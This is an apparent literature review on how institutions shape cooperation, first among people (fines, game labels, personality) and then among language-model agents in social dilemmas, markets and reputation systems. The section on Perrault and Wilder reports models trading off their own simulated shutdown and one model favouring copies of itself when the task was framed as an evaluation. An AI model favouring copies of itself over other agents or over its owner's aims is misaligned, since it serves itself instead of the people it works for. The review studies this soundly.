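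Everyone spent time in one of the environments before playing the one-shot games, so we can't tell whether good incentives made people more generous or bad incentives made them less so. Peysakhovich and Rand expect that Americans would normally behave like the cooperative group, because their everyday institutions already reward cooperation. If they are right, most of the effect came from bad incentives making people less generous.

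The habits may also be short-lived. Participants made all their one-shot decisions without learning the results, so they could not discover that their habits no longer benefited them. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two other experiments in which people could discover this because they kept playing after the game changed to one where cooperation could not last. Cooperation dropped sharply when the game changed, to slightly above its eventual level, and then decayed to almost nothing.

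Even a brief effect can matter where people can settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, because the first few moves may decide which. But not every institution creates a lasting habit. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, changing the payoffs altered how often people cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but not how much they later gave in the dictator game. Peysakhovich and Rand also cite evidence that playing under a reputation system may reduce later trust, and that experiencing a highly competitive market can make people care less about fairness for some time.

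### Penalties and the motives they replace

Formal penalties might leave worse habits than repeated games do, because they can displace the reasons people already had for behaving well. In the best-known example, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt obliged not to impose on the staff, but with a fine in place they could think of the extra time as something they had paid for. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that an outside incentive weakens a person's own motive.

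The parents had been fairly punctual under the old rules, but they did not return to that level of punctuality when those rules were restored. If people's responses to each set of rules stayed fixed as the rules changed, we would expect them to become punctual again.

*The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern over centuries. The Kuba Kingdom in Central Africa, founded in the early 17th century, had courts, juries, a police force and taxes, unlike the villages and chieftaincies around it. People from the kingdom followed rules less and cheated more for money than people from just outside it. Perhaps parents put less effort into teaching honesty when the state enforces it. This is only one kingdom, and the result conflicts with the sixteen-city study, in which people from countries with a strong rule of law punished contributors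 less.

In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand tested whether a formal penalty spreads generosity or crowds it out. They had 516 Americans play ten rounds of a public goods game online in groups of three. Some groups had no penalties. In the others, each player had a 5, 10, 15 or 20% chance of being inspected in every round, and inspected players lost 1.5 points for each point their contribution fell short of the maximum.

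Even with these penalties, players earned more by holding back than by contributing. Each point held back gained a player 0.5 or 0.6 points, depending on the version of the game, while the expected fine was 0.3 points at the highest inspection rate and 0.075 at the lowest. Yet average contributions rose from 46% of the maximum without inspections to about 83% with them, and a 5% chance of inspection raised contributions about as much as a 20% chance.

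Afterwards, everyone played a dictator game with a stranger. People who had played under inspection gave 32.4% of their money and the others gave 25.3%, so the penalty had not crowded out generosity. The gap was 11.6 percentage points when the dictator game came straight after the public goods game, but only 2.6 points when another short game came in between. The difference between the two orders could be chance, but if it isn't, the effect had mostly faded after one short game.

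Unlike Peysakhovich and Rand, Stagnaro and colleagues found no direct effect on how much people paid to punish selfish strangers. They argue that people had learned a rule of thumb about giving rather than a new norm for how everyone ought to behave, since a new norm should have made them more willing to punish people who broke it. Because the two studies conflict, it remains unclear which of these people learned.

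They also surveyed two larger groups of Americans, 707 and 1,705 people, and found that those with more confidence in the police and courts gave more in the dictator game. But confidence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in giving, and generous people may simply be more trusting of everyone, including the police.

Later research gives little support to the idea that penalties usually backfire. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* reports that early studies often found crowding out, but that incentives often succeed in more recent ones. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* cites two meta-analyses in which punishments and rewards raised cooperation. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* found that even fines too small to change a selfish player's best move raised cooperation.

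Most of that evidence concerns behaviour while the incentive is in force. Fewer experiments test what happens after it ends, but their results are fairly encouraging. *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) found that contributions to a public good did not immediately return to their original level when rewards or sanctions ended, and that the effect of rewards was much more persistent than that of sanctions. *The not so gentle push* (D'Adda, Capraro and Tavoni, 2015) used defaults, social norms, incentives or regulation to influence people's choices in a dictator game, and found positive effects on later games where none of these was used.

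The day-care fine cannot have failed only because it was small, since the expected fines in Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment were also too small to deter a selfish player. A more likely reason is that most parents already came on time out of consideration for the staff, and the fine displaced this strong motive. Players in the public goods game, by contrast, contributed less than half the maximum without inspections, and they may have taken the fine as a sign of what the experimenters expected. If this is right, adding penalties is riskiest where people already cooperate without them.

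### What a new name can change

In some experiments, only the name of the institution changes. In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), 48 male Stanford students played seven rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half were told it was the Wall Street Game and half that it was the Community Game. Dormitory advisers who knew the students had already predicted who would cooperate.

First-round cooperation was at least 30 percentage points higher in the Community Game, and the advisers' predictions were useless. Israeli air force trainees behaved similarly in a version with Hebrew names, and their instructors' predictions were no better. People also underestimated the name's effect. Even when the researchers pointed out the two names, predictions changed by only 15 to 20 points.

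The name could have changed what players wanted or what they expected from each other. A conditional cooperator who hears the word "community" may cooperate because they expect the other player, who heard it too, to do the same. Later experiments favour the explanation based on expectations. The effect of the name disappeared when only one of the two players controlled their own move, and when the players moved one after the other. If the word had made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in those versions too. If institutions are defined by what people expect of one another, renaming the game changes the institution even though the payoffs stay the same.

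If the effect of a game's name depends on players' expectations, it may vary with what they associate with that name. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* lists several studies in which people cooperated more under the community label. But *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that people contributed more under the Wall Street name in a repeated game with a first and a second mover. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* found that framing had mixed effects in public goods games, and that both beliefs and social preferences predicted contributions.

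A related finding has failed to replicate. Kay and Ross reported in 2003 that people became more willing to cooperate after unscrambling sentences containing words about cooperation rather than competition. Their experiment had only 56 participants. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin (2018), in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated it with 346 students in Argentina and found no effect on what the students intended to do, what they expected of others, or which names they thought suited the game. They had to reconstruct some of the original materials, which no longer existed. Liberman and colleagues named the game openly, so this result does not directly contradict theirs, but it is a reason for caution about large effects of wording in small samples.

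### Stable people in strong situations

If advisers who live alongside students can't predict which of them will cooperate, perhaps there is no stable tendency to predict. The psychologist Walter Mischel raised a broader version of this doubt in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), which started the person–situation debate. He argued that measures of personality traits rarely correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in behaviour.

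But a weak tendency could have gone undetected, since an experiment with 48 people would miss a true correlation of 0.3 nearly half the time. The advisers had also formed their opinions in a dormitory, where students meet the same people every day, and a game for money may call for different behaviour. Their failure shows only that reputation was a poor guide to this game, not that the students had no lasting differences.

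In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) collected decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who paid to help others in one game tended to do so in other games too. The same person's decisions an average of 124 days apart correlated about as strongly as their decisions in different games. The researchers call this stable inclination to help a cooperative phenotype.

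People's consistency across settings has limits. A person's cooperation did not predict whether they would pay to punish selfishness, so someone who reliably contributes may not help to enforce the rules. *Who cooperates in repeated games* found that giving in the dictator game did not predict how often people cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense if much of the cooperation in repeated games is strategic.

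Situations can have large effects on cooperation while the differences between people remain stable. Suppose three people contribute 2, 6 and 10 tokens without sanctions and 12, 16 and 20 tokens with them. The sanctions raise everyone's contribution by 10 tokens but leave the differences between the three unchanged, so their contributions in the two regimes are perfectly correlated. An experiment needs to measure both the change in the average and the correlation, because neither can be inferred from the other.

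Now suppose that the three people contribute 16, 14 and 12 tokens with sanctions. The average still rises from 6 to 14, but the person who gave most without sanctions now gives least, perhaps because that person resents being threatened. Someone looking for a general trait of cooperativeness would call these people inconsistent, although each might respond to sanctions the same way every time.

In an answer to the debate that also covers this case, Mischel and Shoda describe personality as a set of if–then patterns. For example, if an adult warned one child at the summer camp they studied, she lashed out. In their account, different situations bring different expectations, goals and feelings to mind, and the stable part of a person is how these connect to one another and to behaviour.

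Psychologists call a situation strong when it gives almost everyone the same reason to act the same way. The threat of losing their licence plates put diplomats in a strong situation, whereas their earlier immunity had left them in a weak one. Their parking record after 2002 would therefore have been nearly useless for predicting how they would park in a city that could not penalise them. Their earlier record would have predicted this better, at least for diplomats who had not yet changed their habits.

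Human evidence is hardest to apply to AI agents on that last condition. The diplomats changed as they gained experience of New York, the day-care parents changed when their day-care introduced a fine, and people in the laboratory changed in less than 20 minutes. A person's if–then patterns therefore depend partly on the settings they have recently been in. When a company moves an AI agent without retraining the model, the model's weights stay the same. Experience of the old setting can then affect the agent's behaviour only through records or instructions that move with it, and the agent's owner can delete these.

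## Do the same AI models cooperate when the rules of the game change?

An experimenter can put an AI model under several sets of rules without its remembering the earlier ones, which nobody could do with the diplomats in New York. *CoopEval* reports such an experiment on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two. The models played four social dilemmas with no added rules and with each of four kinds of mechanism that might support cooperation, making more than 50,000 decisions in all. All six are older than the leading models of late 2026.

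Two of the dilemmas are familiar. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pot, which grows by half before they share it.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but either could earn 6 by naming 4 instead. Each seller keeps gaining by undercutting the other until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

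With no added rules, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of cases. Its cooperation was not clearly generosity, because in some cases its written reasoning correctly identified the better move and it still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

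### How the mechanisms make cooperation pay

Under repetition, the same players meet for five rounds on average, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate can therefore expect to earn 10 points each. A player who defects from the start, against a partner who then never cooperates again, can expect 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, or 7 in total. The break-even chance of another round is 50%, as it was with the earlier payoffs, so at 80% cooperation is comfortably the better choice.

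The agents could see only the last three rounds, but even a short punishment would outweigh the gain from defecting. An agent that defects gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point in each round of punishment. Over three rounds, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points, allowing for the chance that the game ends first.

Under reputation, agents get a new random partner every round and see a record of that partner's recent games. The experiments used a simple record, which shows only what happened in the partner's own games, and a fuller one, which also shows what the partner's former partners had done before those games, and so on back through earlier partners. In theory, the extra detail lets an agent distinguish someone who exploited a cooperator from someone who punished a cheat.

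Mediation has three steps. Each agent first proposes a mediator, a published rule that chooses moves for the agents who delegate to it, based on how many do. The agents then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the one with the most votes takes effect. Finally, each agent either delegates or plays for itself. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If a player's partner delegates, the player earns 2 points by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects as well. If the partner does not delegate, the mediator defects on the player's behalf, so the player earns the same as it would by defecting itself.

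Agents propose and vote on contracts through the same steps, but a contract is a set of point transfers between players, and it takes effect only if everyone signs it. Suppose a contract makes any defector give the other player 2 points. A cooperator then ends with 2 points and a defector with 1, whatever the other player does, so neither player gains by defecting and the dilemma disappears.

The researchers prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone, but some other outcome is better for every player. Then mediation and contracts can each support the better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too, if another round is likely enough. In the proof, everyone follows the better pattern and returns to the old equilibrium if anyone departs. These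 strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning players would still have reason to carry out their threats if someone did depart. The simpler version of reputation satisfies only a weaker form of the theorem, in which the threats need not be credible.

The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Defecting is still an equilibrium if everyone expects everyone else to defect and reject every contract.

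### The same models under six sets of rules

This table converts the average payoffs to a scale on which 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
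| Reputation, simpler version | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts worked best on average but not in every game. Repetition worked better than contracts or mediation in the trust game, but it recovered only a third of the possible gains in the public goods game. One likely reason is that with three players, an agent that punishes a free-rider by no longer contributing also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong.

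Every model met the same mix of partners, so this tests whether models are interchangeable more fairly than a game against copies of themselves would. They were not interchangeable, even under strong rules. With no mechanism, the models' average scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.14, but under mediation they ranged from 0.24 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning. Mediation helps only those who use it, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. Among diplomats, by contrast, the threat of losing their licence plates almost eliminated the differences. An agent has to work out why delegating is a good idea, which is harder than understanding that threat.

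The scores for mediation and contracts also depend on how well the models write rules. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts they proposed made cooperating at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, most models achieved this only 50 to 67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, because the other models usually recognised it and voted for it. The experimenters kept the models the same and changed the rules, but they let the models write some of those rules. A group of only weaker models would probably have ended up with worse contracts.

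Two related studies give some idea of how far these results extend. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) placed 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents, each good at producing different things, in a marketplace. According to the summary in *Guardrails Between Agents*, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade outperformed both costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. But *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents bargained poorly when their positions were unequal, which fits the trouble models had writing contracts for the trust game.

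### Why reputation did so little

The low scores for reputation are surprising, given how much people rely on it. The agents did use the records, but mostly to find reasons to defect. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, as a punisher would. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which removes the reason for building a good record.

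Early defections hurt cooperation. In the first round, all the agents except the Gemini models free-rode in the public goods game and undercut their partners in the traveller's dilemma 50 to 100% of the time. When partners change every round, a few early defections appear in many later partners' records, and each one can prompt another defection.

Giving the agents more information made outcomes worse on average, and a longer memory or a higher chance of further rounds generally did too. The theory predicts that a higher chance of further rounds should help, because a good reputation is worth more to someone who expects to play for longer. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later account of the project, that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states its payments outright, whereas an agent has to interpret a list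 of past games. Under reputation, the agents' reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies 58% of the time, far more often than under any other mechanism.

Tewolde also warns that these results concern particular versions of each mechanism. For example, the agents had no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour, and an agreed standard might have made the same records much more useful. Other reputation experiments have used different designs, and some had more success.

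When the game was repeated, changing the chance of another round made little difference to cooperation. This does not show whether the models weigh the future, because the researchers tested only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These values are all above the threshold of 0.5, so a player who calculated perfectly would have cooperated at each. A test at 0.3 would be more informative, because an agent that still cooperated there would be following a habit or a norm, or would have miscalculated.

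### When better earners become more common

Companies tend to copy agents that earn more and retire those that earn less. To simulate this, the researchers began with equal numbers of each model and used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology in which a type becomes more common when it earns more than the others. At each of 1,000 steps, they multiplied each model's share of the population by e^(0.1 × its average payoff), then rescaled the shares to add up to one.

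Without a mechanism, this selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points against the original mix, while the other models averaged 1.17, partly by exploiting GPT-4o. If that gap had stayed constant, the ratio of GPT-4o to the other models in the population would have fallen by about 4% at each step. As GPT-4o disappeared, the others lost the partner they had been exploiting and ended with 1 point each.

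With a mechanism, selection raised the score to 0.99 under repetition and to almost exactly 1 under mediation and contracts. GPT-4o again did badly, but for the opposite reason. Under mediation in the prisoner's dilemma, it earned 1.31 points because it kept failing to take part in the arrangement that earned every other model 1.75 or more. As such agents became rarer, the others met reliable partners more often. The researchers could not run the test for reputation because partners changed every round and a payoff could not be assigned to each pairing of models.

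These figures probably overstate how stable the cooperation would be, because the population could only shift between six existing models and no new strategy could appear during the 1,000 steps. A company could, for example, train an agent to find loopholes in contracts, which the test did not include. Still, the scores near 1 show that at least one of the six models could cooperate almost perfectly under each of the three mechanisms, and that its payoff from cooperating was high enough for it to take over the population.

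### Newer models and partners who think alike

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reran the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with nine models, including GPT-4o again, GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

They then told each agent how similar its decisions were to its partner's, as a percentage. If the partner matches cooperation with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2b on average. Mutual defection earns 1, so cooperating looks better when b is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Six of the nine models acted more or less as if they accepted it. They defected at 0% similarity, cooperated fully at 100%, and completed the switch somewhere between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected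 at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all above 90%.

Adding one sentence about the partner thus made models that had reliably defected cooperate reliably, with no change to the payoffs. But Gemini and Claude also cooperated when the similarity score in that sentence was meaningless because it came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls, so an institution that works this way would be easy to fake.

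Kundu and colleagues also computed real similarity scores from the models' answers to standard tests. With scores based on moral questions or personality tests, the models recovered about 72% of the possible gains, which the researchers rank just above mediation. This ranking favours the similarity scores too much, because the 72% comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone, whereas the 0.70 for mediation is an average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mediation reached 0.83 and repetition reached 0.77, although with a somewhat different set of models.

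### Did the models defect because they were told to?

Every game in *CoopEval* came with the instruction "Your objective is to maximize your total points". In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting is the correct way to follow that instruction. A model that would cooperate without the instruction might defect here because its developers trained it to do what users ask, so the score of 0.07 could reflect obedience rather than selfishness.

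The models' written reasoning fits this reading. Most of it was about how to earn the most points, and in the games without a mechanism the models almost never mentioned trust or the common good. But selfish models would produce the same kind of reasoning.

The researchers included the instruction on purpose, because a game is a dilemma only for players who want the points. Tewolde adds that whoever runs a platform often cannot choose its agents' goals, so it is useful to know which rules work even when agents care only about their own payoff. These are good reasons for comparing the mechanisms this way. The instruction was the same under all of them, so it cannot explain why contracts scored 0.80 and reputation 0.23. However, the experiment could not test whether modern models are selfish by disposition, so it does not support the conclusion that they are.

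*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) makes a more general version of the objection. It defines a stake as anything an agent acts as if it cares about, and distinguishes two sources of stakes. Some exist only in the text given to the model, such as a payoff or an instruction to maximise it. Others come from training and stay with the model in every situation, such as a tendency to agree with the majority or to please the user. The paper argues that when an experimenter supplies the stake, the results follow largely from the payoffs, and we learn little about the stakes the model would bring to a situation where the text supplied none. Laboratory games with people have the same limitation, but we already know a good deal about what people care about outside the laboratory.

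They give the example of a purchasing agent whose owner has told it to "get a good deal" and which also tries to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a numerical score. How the agent balances the two depends on its training and on how it interprets the instruction, so no one could predict the balance from a payoff table.

I think this argument is right about disposition but attributes too much of the results to the payoffs. The theorem gives much the same guarantee for every mechanism, and a player who followed the payoffs perfectly could have cooperated under any of them, yet the models scored between 0.23 and 0.80. The payoffs cannot explain that gap, so part of the explanation must lie in the models, though it may be their ability to work out a good strategy rather than anything they care about.

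Anagnou and Salge propose three comparisons that would help answer the objection. The first gives a model the same situation twice, once with explicit payoffs and once with only a description that leaves the model to judge what matters. The second compares a model before and after fine-tuning to show which stage of training a tendency came from. The third takes groups of agents that can actually affect one another and removes their means of rewarding or punishing, to see whether the behaviour persists. They add that all three should measure actions, because an agent may apologise and promise to do better without changing what it does.

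*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) instead removes the conflict between the instruction and cooperation by letting agents help each other without lowering their own payoff. An agent told to maximise its own payoff then has no reason to withhold help, so if it does, the instruction doesn't explain why.

Removing the instruction does not make the test neutral, though, because other wording has to replace it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) studied two social dilemmas in which the prompt contained a default answer. The default's influence depended more on how the prompt phrased it than on which model was playing.

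### Newer models without the instruction

Perrault and Wilder's *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) comes closest to the first of these comparisons, with much newer models (GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1). In their simulation, agents earn credits by doing tasks and pay 10 credits a round to keep running. An agent whose balance falls below zero shuts down for good. Each agent chooses between packages that give different amounts to itself and to another agent, and the prompt includes the line "There is no correct answer; the choice is yours."

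The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the other agent would never learn of the choice. In the second, future partners would see it. In the third, the prompt described the situation as an evaluation that would be run many times and scored by the average credits a model obtained.

When choices were private, Claude Fable acted as if a credit for almost any other agent was worth as much as a credit for itself, and it accepted its own shutdown to keep the other agent running. The main exception was an agent described in the prompt as spending its spare credits on video games. Claude Fable behaved much the same when choices were public. GPT Sol valued another agent's credits as much as its own if that agent was a copy of itself or had similar goals, and less otherwise, but it became more generous to others when its choices were public. GLM behaved much like GPT Sol.

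Without an instruction to maximise, these models did not all behave like the defectors in *CoopEval*, and they differed from one another. When the prompt named credits as the measure of success, GPT Sol and GLM became much less cooperative. Claude Fable began to favour copies of itself over other agents, rather than simply turning selfish. This supports the objection about instructed payoffs, but not conclusively, because the third prompt also mentioned an evaluation and repeated runs, either of which could have affected the models.

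The generous choices may not reflect a stable disposition either. GPT Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to an agent the prompt called its "continuation", but almost never did so when the prompt called the agent its "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder conclude that current models do not have very stable dispositions in this area, and that results from one setting may not predict behaviour in another. Spending imaginary credits in an obvious simulation may also be easier than giving up something the agent's owner wants.

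### Markets in which only the rules changed

In a market, two agents can both gain from a trade and still fail to make it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested how much the rules of trading affect such failures. Each market had four buyers, who valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best result is three trades between the keenest buyers and the cheapest sellers, which together create gains of 70 + 45 + 5, or 120. The values, costs and payoff instructions never changed, but the rules took five forms:

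- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a central rule matches buyers with sellers.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers accept one or pass.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers name prices and sellers accept one or pass.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer, make a new one or pass.
- In bilateral bargaining, each buyer meets one random seller, both name a price, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

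The next table shows the percentage of the possible gains that each model achieved, in markets where every agent ran on the same model:

| Market rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bid | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
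| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The rules mattered about as much as the choice of model. The most useful result is that Gemini achieved more than twice as much as Claude in bilateral bargaining but less than half as much in the double auction. Someone who had tested both models in only one of these markets would have chosen the wrong one for the other. The contributions of students in Melbourne and Athens also switched order when the rules changed.

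Part of the difference between markets comes from how buyers and sellers are paired, rather than from how the agents behave. Under bilateral bargaining, a buyer willing to pay a lot may be paired by chance with a seller who needs a high price. Even if every pair that could benefit made a trade, total gains would average 101.25 across all possible pairings, about 84% of the maximum. Gemini's 81% is therefore close to the best achievable, and for the other models, only the shortfall below 84% comes from pairs that failed to agree.

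The rules also determined who benefited. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers named the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers named them. The side that named prices gave most of the gains away, apparently to make sure that someone accepted. An owner who saw an agent offer generous terms might think it kind, but the same model took most of the gains when the other side named the prices.

These results concern how well agents coordinate more than whether they are willing to give something up, because the models were not playing a social dilemma. *House Rules* comes closer to testing that willingness, with agents that buy code from one another while competing in a poker tournament. The researchers changed the rules for reviews or payment but kept the same prompt, which encouraged cooperation. Agents made an average of 12.2 purchases in three hours with public reviews and 2.5 without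 reviews. Purchases rose to 32 when sellers still earned money but buyers no longer paid.

Unsurprisingly, agents take more of what is free. The effect of reviews is more interesting, but it has at least two possible explanations. Reviews may have made sellers more honest because a bad one would reduce their later sales, or they may simply have helped buyers identify which code was worth having. An experimenter could separate the two by showing reviews to buyers while telling sellers that nobody would see them.

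## Does reputation keep AI agents cooperative?

Public reviews can make a seller more honest only if later buyers read them and avoid sellers who cheat. Any reputation works this way. Agents who will never meet again cannot repay each other, but they can practise indirect reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who have cooperated with others.

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. A donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b, or can refuse and lose nothing. Partners change every round, and each player alternates between roles. Suppose everyone can see the past and refuses to help anyone who has ever refused. A player who keeps helping loses c as a donor and receives b in the next round. If a payoff in the next round is worth γ times as much as one now, each pair of rounds is worth γb − c. A player who refuses saves c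 but gets no more help, so even a selfish player should help if γ is at least c/b. When b is five times c, a γ of 0.2 is enough.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. They also prove that selfish players have no reason to help if only the donor and recipient see what happened, or if everyone knows which round will be last.

### Judging a refusal to help

Refusing anyone who has ever refused is a crude policy, because some refusals are punishments. Suppose Ben has refused to help everyone he has met, and Ana now refuses to help Ben. Whether this should count against Ana depends on the assessment rule, which is the rule observers use to turn an act into a reputation. Under four well-known rules, observers would judge a donor as follows:

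| Rule | Helps someone good | Refuses someone good | Helps someone bad | Refuses someone bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under image scoring, Ana gets a bad reputation if she refuses to help Ben, a free-rider, and others may then refuse to help her. Helping him is the safest way to protect her reputation, so he benefits from free-riding. Under simple standing and stern judging, she can refuse him and keep her good reputation. These two rules differ only if she helps him, which leaves her reputation good under simple standing but makes it bad under stern judging.

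A language model could apply an assessment rule in two roles. When an agent judges its own partners, the rule is part of that agent's disposition. But if a marketplace uses a model to rate all its traders, that model's rule becomes part of the institution and applies to every other agent.

### How language models judge

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) worked out which rules 21 language models used to judge people. They wrote 43,200 short scenes in which one person helped or refused to help another who was asking for something, such as money or food. They told the model whether it had previously thought the second person good or bad, then had it call the first person good or bad. They averaged each model's answers for each combination of act and reputation, and compared the resulting four probabilities with the four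 rules.

Nearly every model approved of helping good people. The next table shows how often seven of the models approved of the other three acts, in per cent:

| Model | Refusing someone good | Helping someone bad | Refusing someone bad | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.5 | 99.6 | 62.1 | Between image scoring and simple standing |
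| GPT-4o | 19.7 | 99.7 | 68.5 | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 | 26.5 | 82.6 | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0 | 46.1 | 0.7 | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Grok 2 | 0.0 | 72.3 | 50.6 | None |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.9 | 100.0 | 83.5 | None |

In most families, newer and larger models had moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Some of this movement is leniency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved of refusing bad people far more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku did, but it also approved more often of refusing good people, which all four rules condemn. Its judgements did depend more on the recipient's reputation, since its two approval rates differ by 48 percentage points, compared with 13 for Haiku. Its figures exclude many scenes, often ones about refusals, in which it declined to judge anyone on so little information.

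The models' judgements also changed with details that none of the rules mention. Names that suggested a person's gender or region had some effect, and the kind of help requested had a larger one. Haiku was fairly consistent, while Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied greatly.

All of these models are now old. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a three-player public goods game. Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, much as image scoring does. This does not show that the movement towards simple standing has reversed, because Wei and colleagues described an abstract game with actions called X and Y, while Pires and colleagues described everyday scenes.

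Wei and colleagues also calculated which rules best protect cooperation in such groups. Under all of the most robust rules, a good player should contribute when both partners are good and withhold when exactly one is bad. The two models approved of withholding in only a minority of cases with one bad partner, even after the researchers explained that it can be justified. They approved more often when both partners were bad.

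### The best public rule is the worst private one

Pires and colleagues then simulated what would happen if everyone adopted a model's verdicts. Each of the 100 players always helped, never helped, or helped only those they considered good, and players tended to copy strategies that earned more. Recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, and players occasionally made mistakes.

When everyone shared the same opinion of each player, players helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model close to stern judging, did best. GPT-4o did poorly for a model close to simple standing, because it excused a fifth of refusals to help good people.

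The order reversed when each player kept a private opinion of everyone else. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule fell almost to zero, while rules close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, still supported a moderate amount.

Disagreements spread under stern judging. Suppose one observer mistakenly thinks Ben is bad, while everyone else thinks he is good. When Ana helps Ben, that observer judges her bad and the others judge her good, so they now disagree about Ana too. They will also disagree about anyone who later helps Ana or refuses to. Under image scoring, they would all approve of Ana because she helped, whatever they think of Ben. This rule ignores the recipient's reputation, so it treats justified and unjustified refusals alike, but it also prevents a mistake about one person from affecting the judgement of another.

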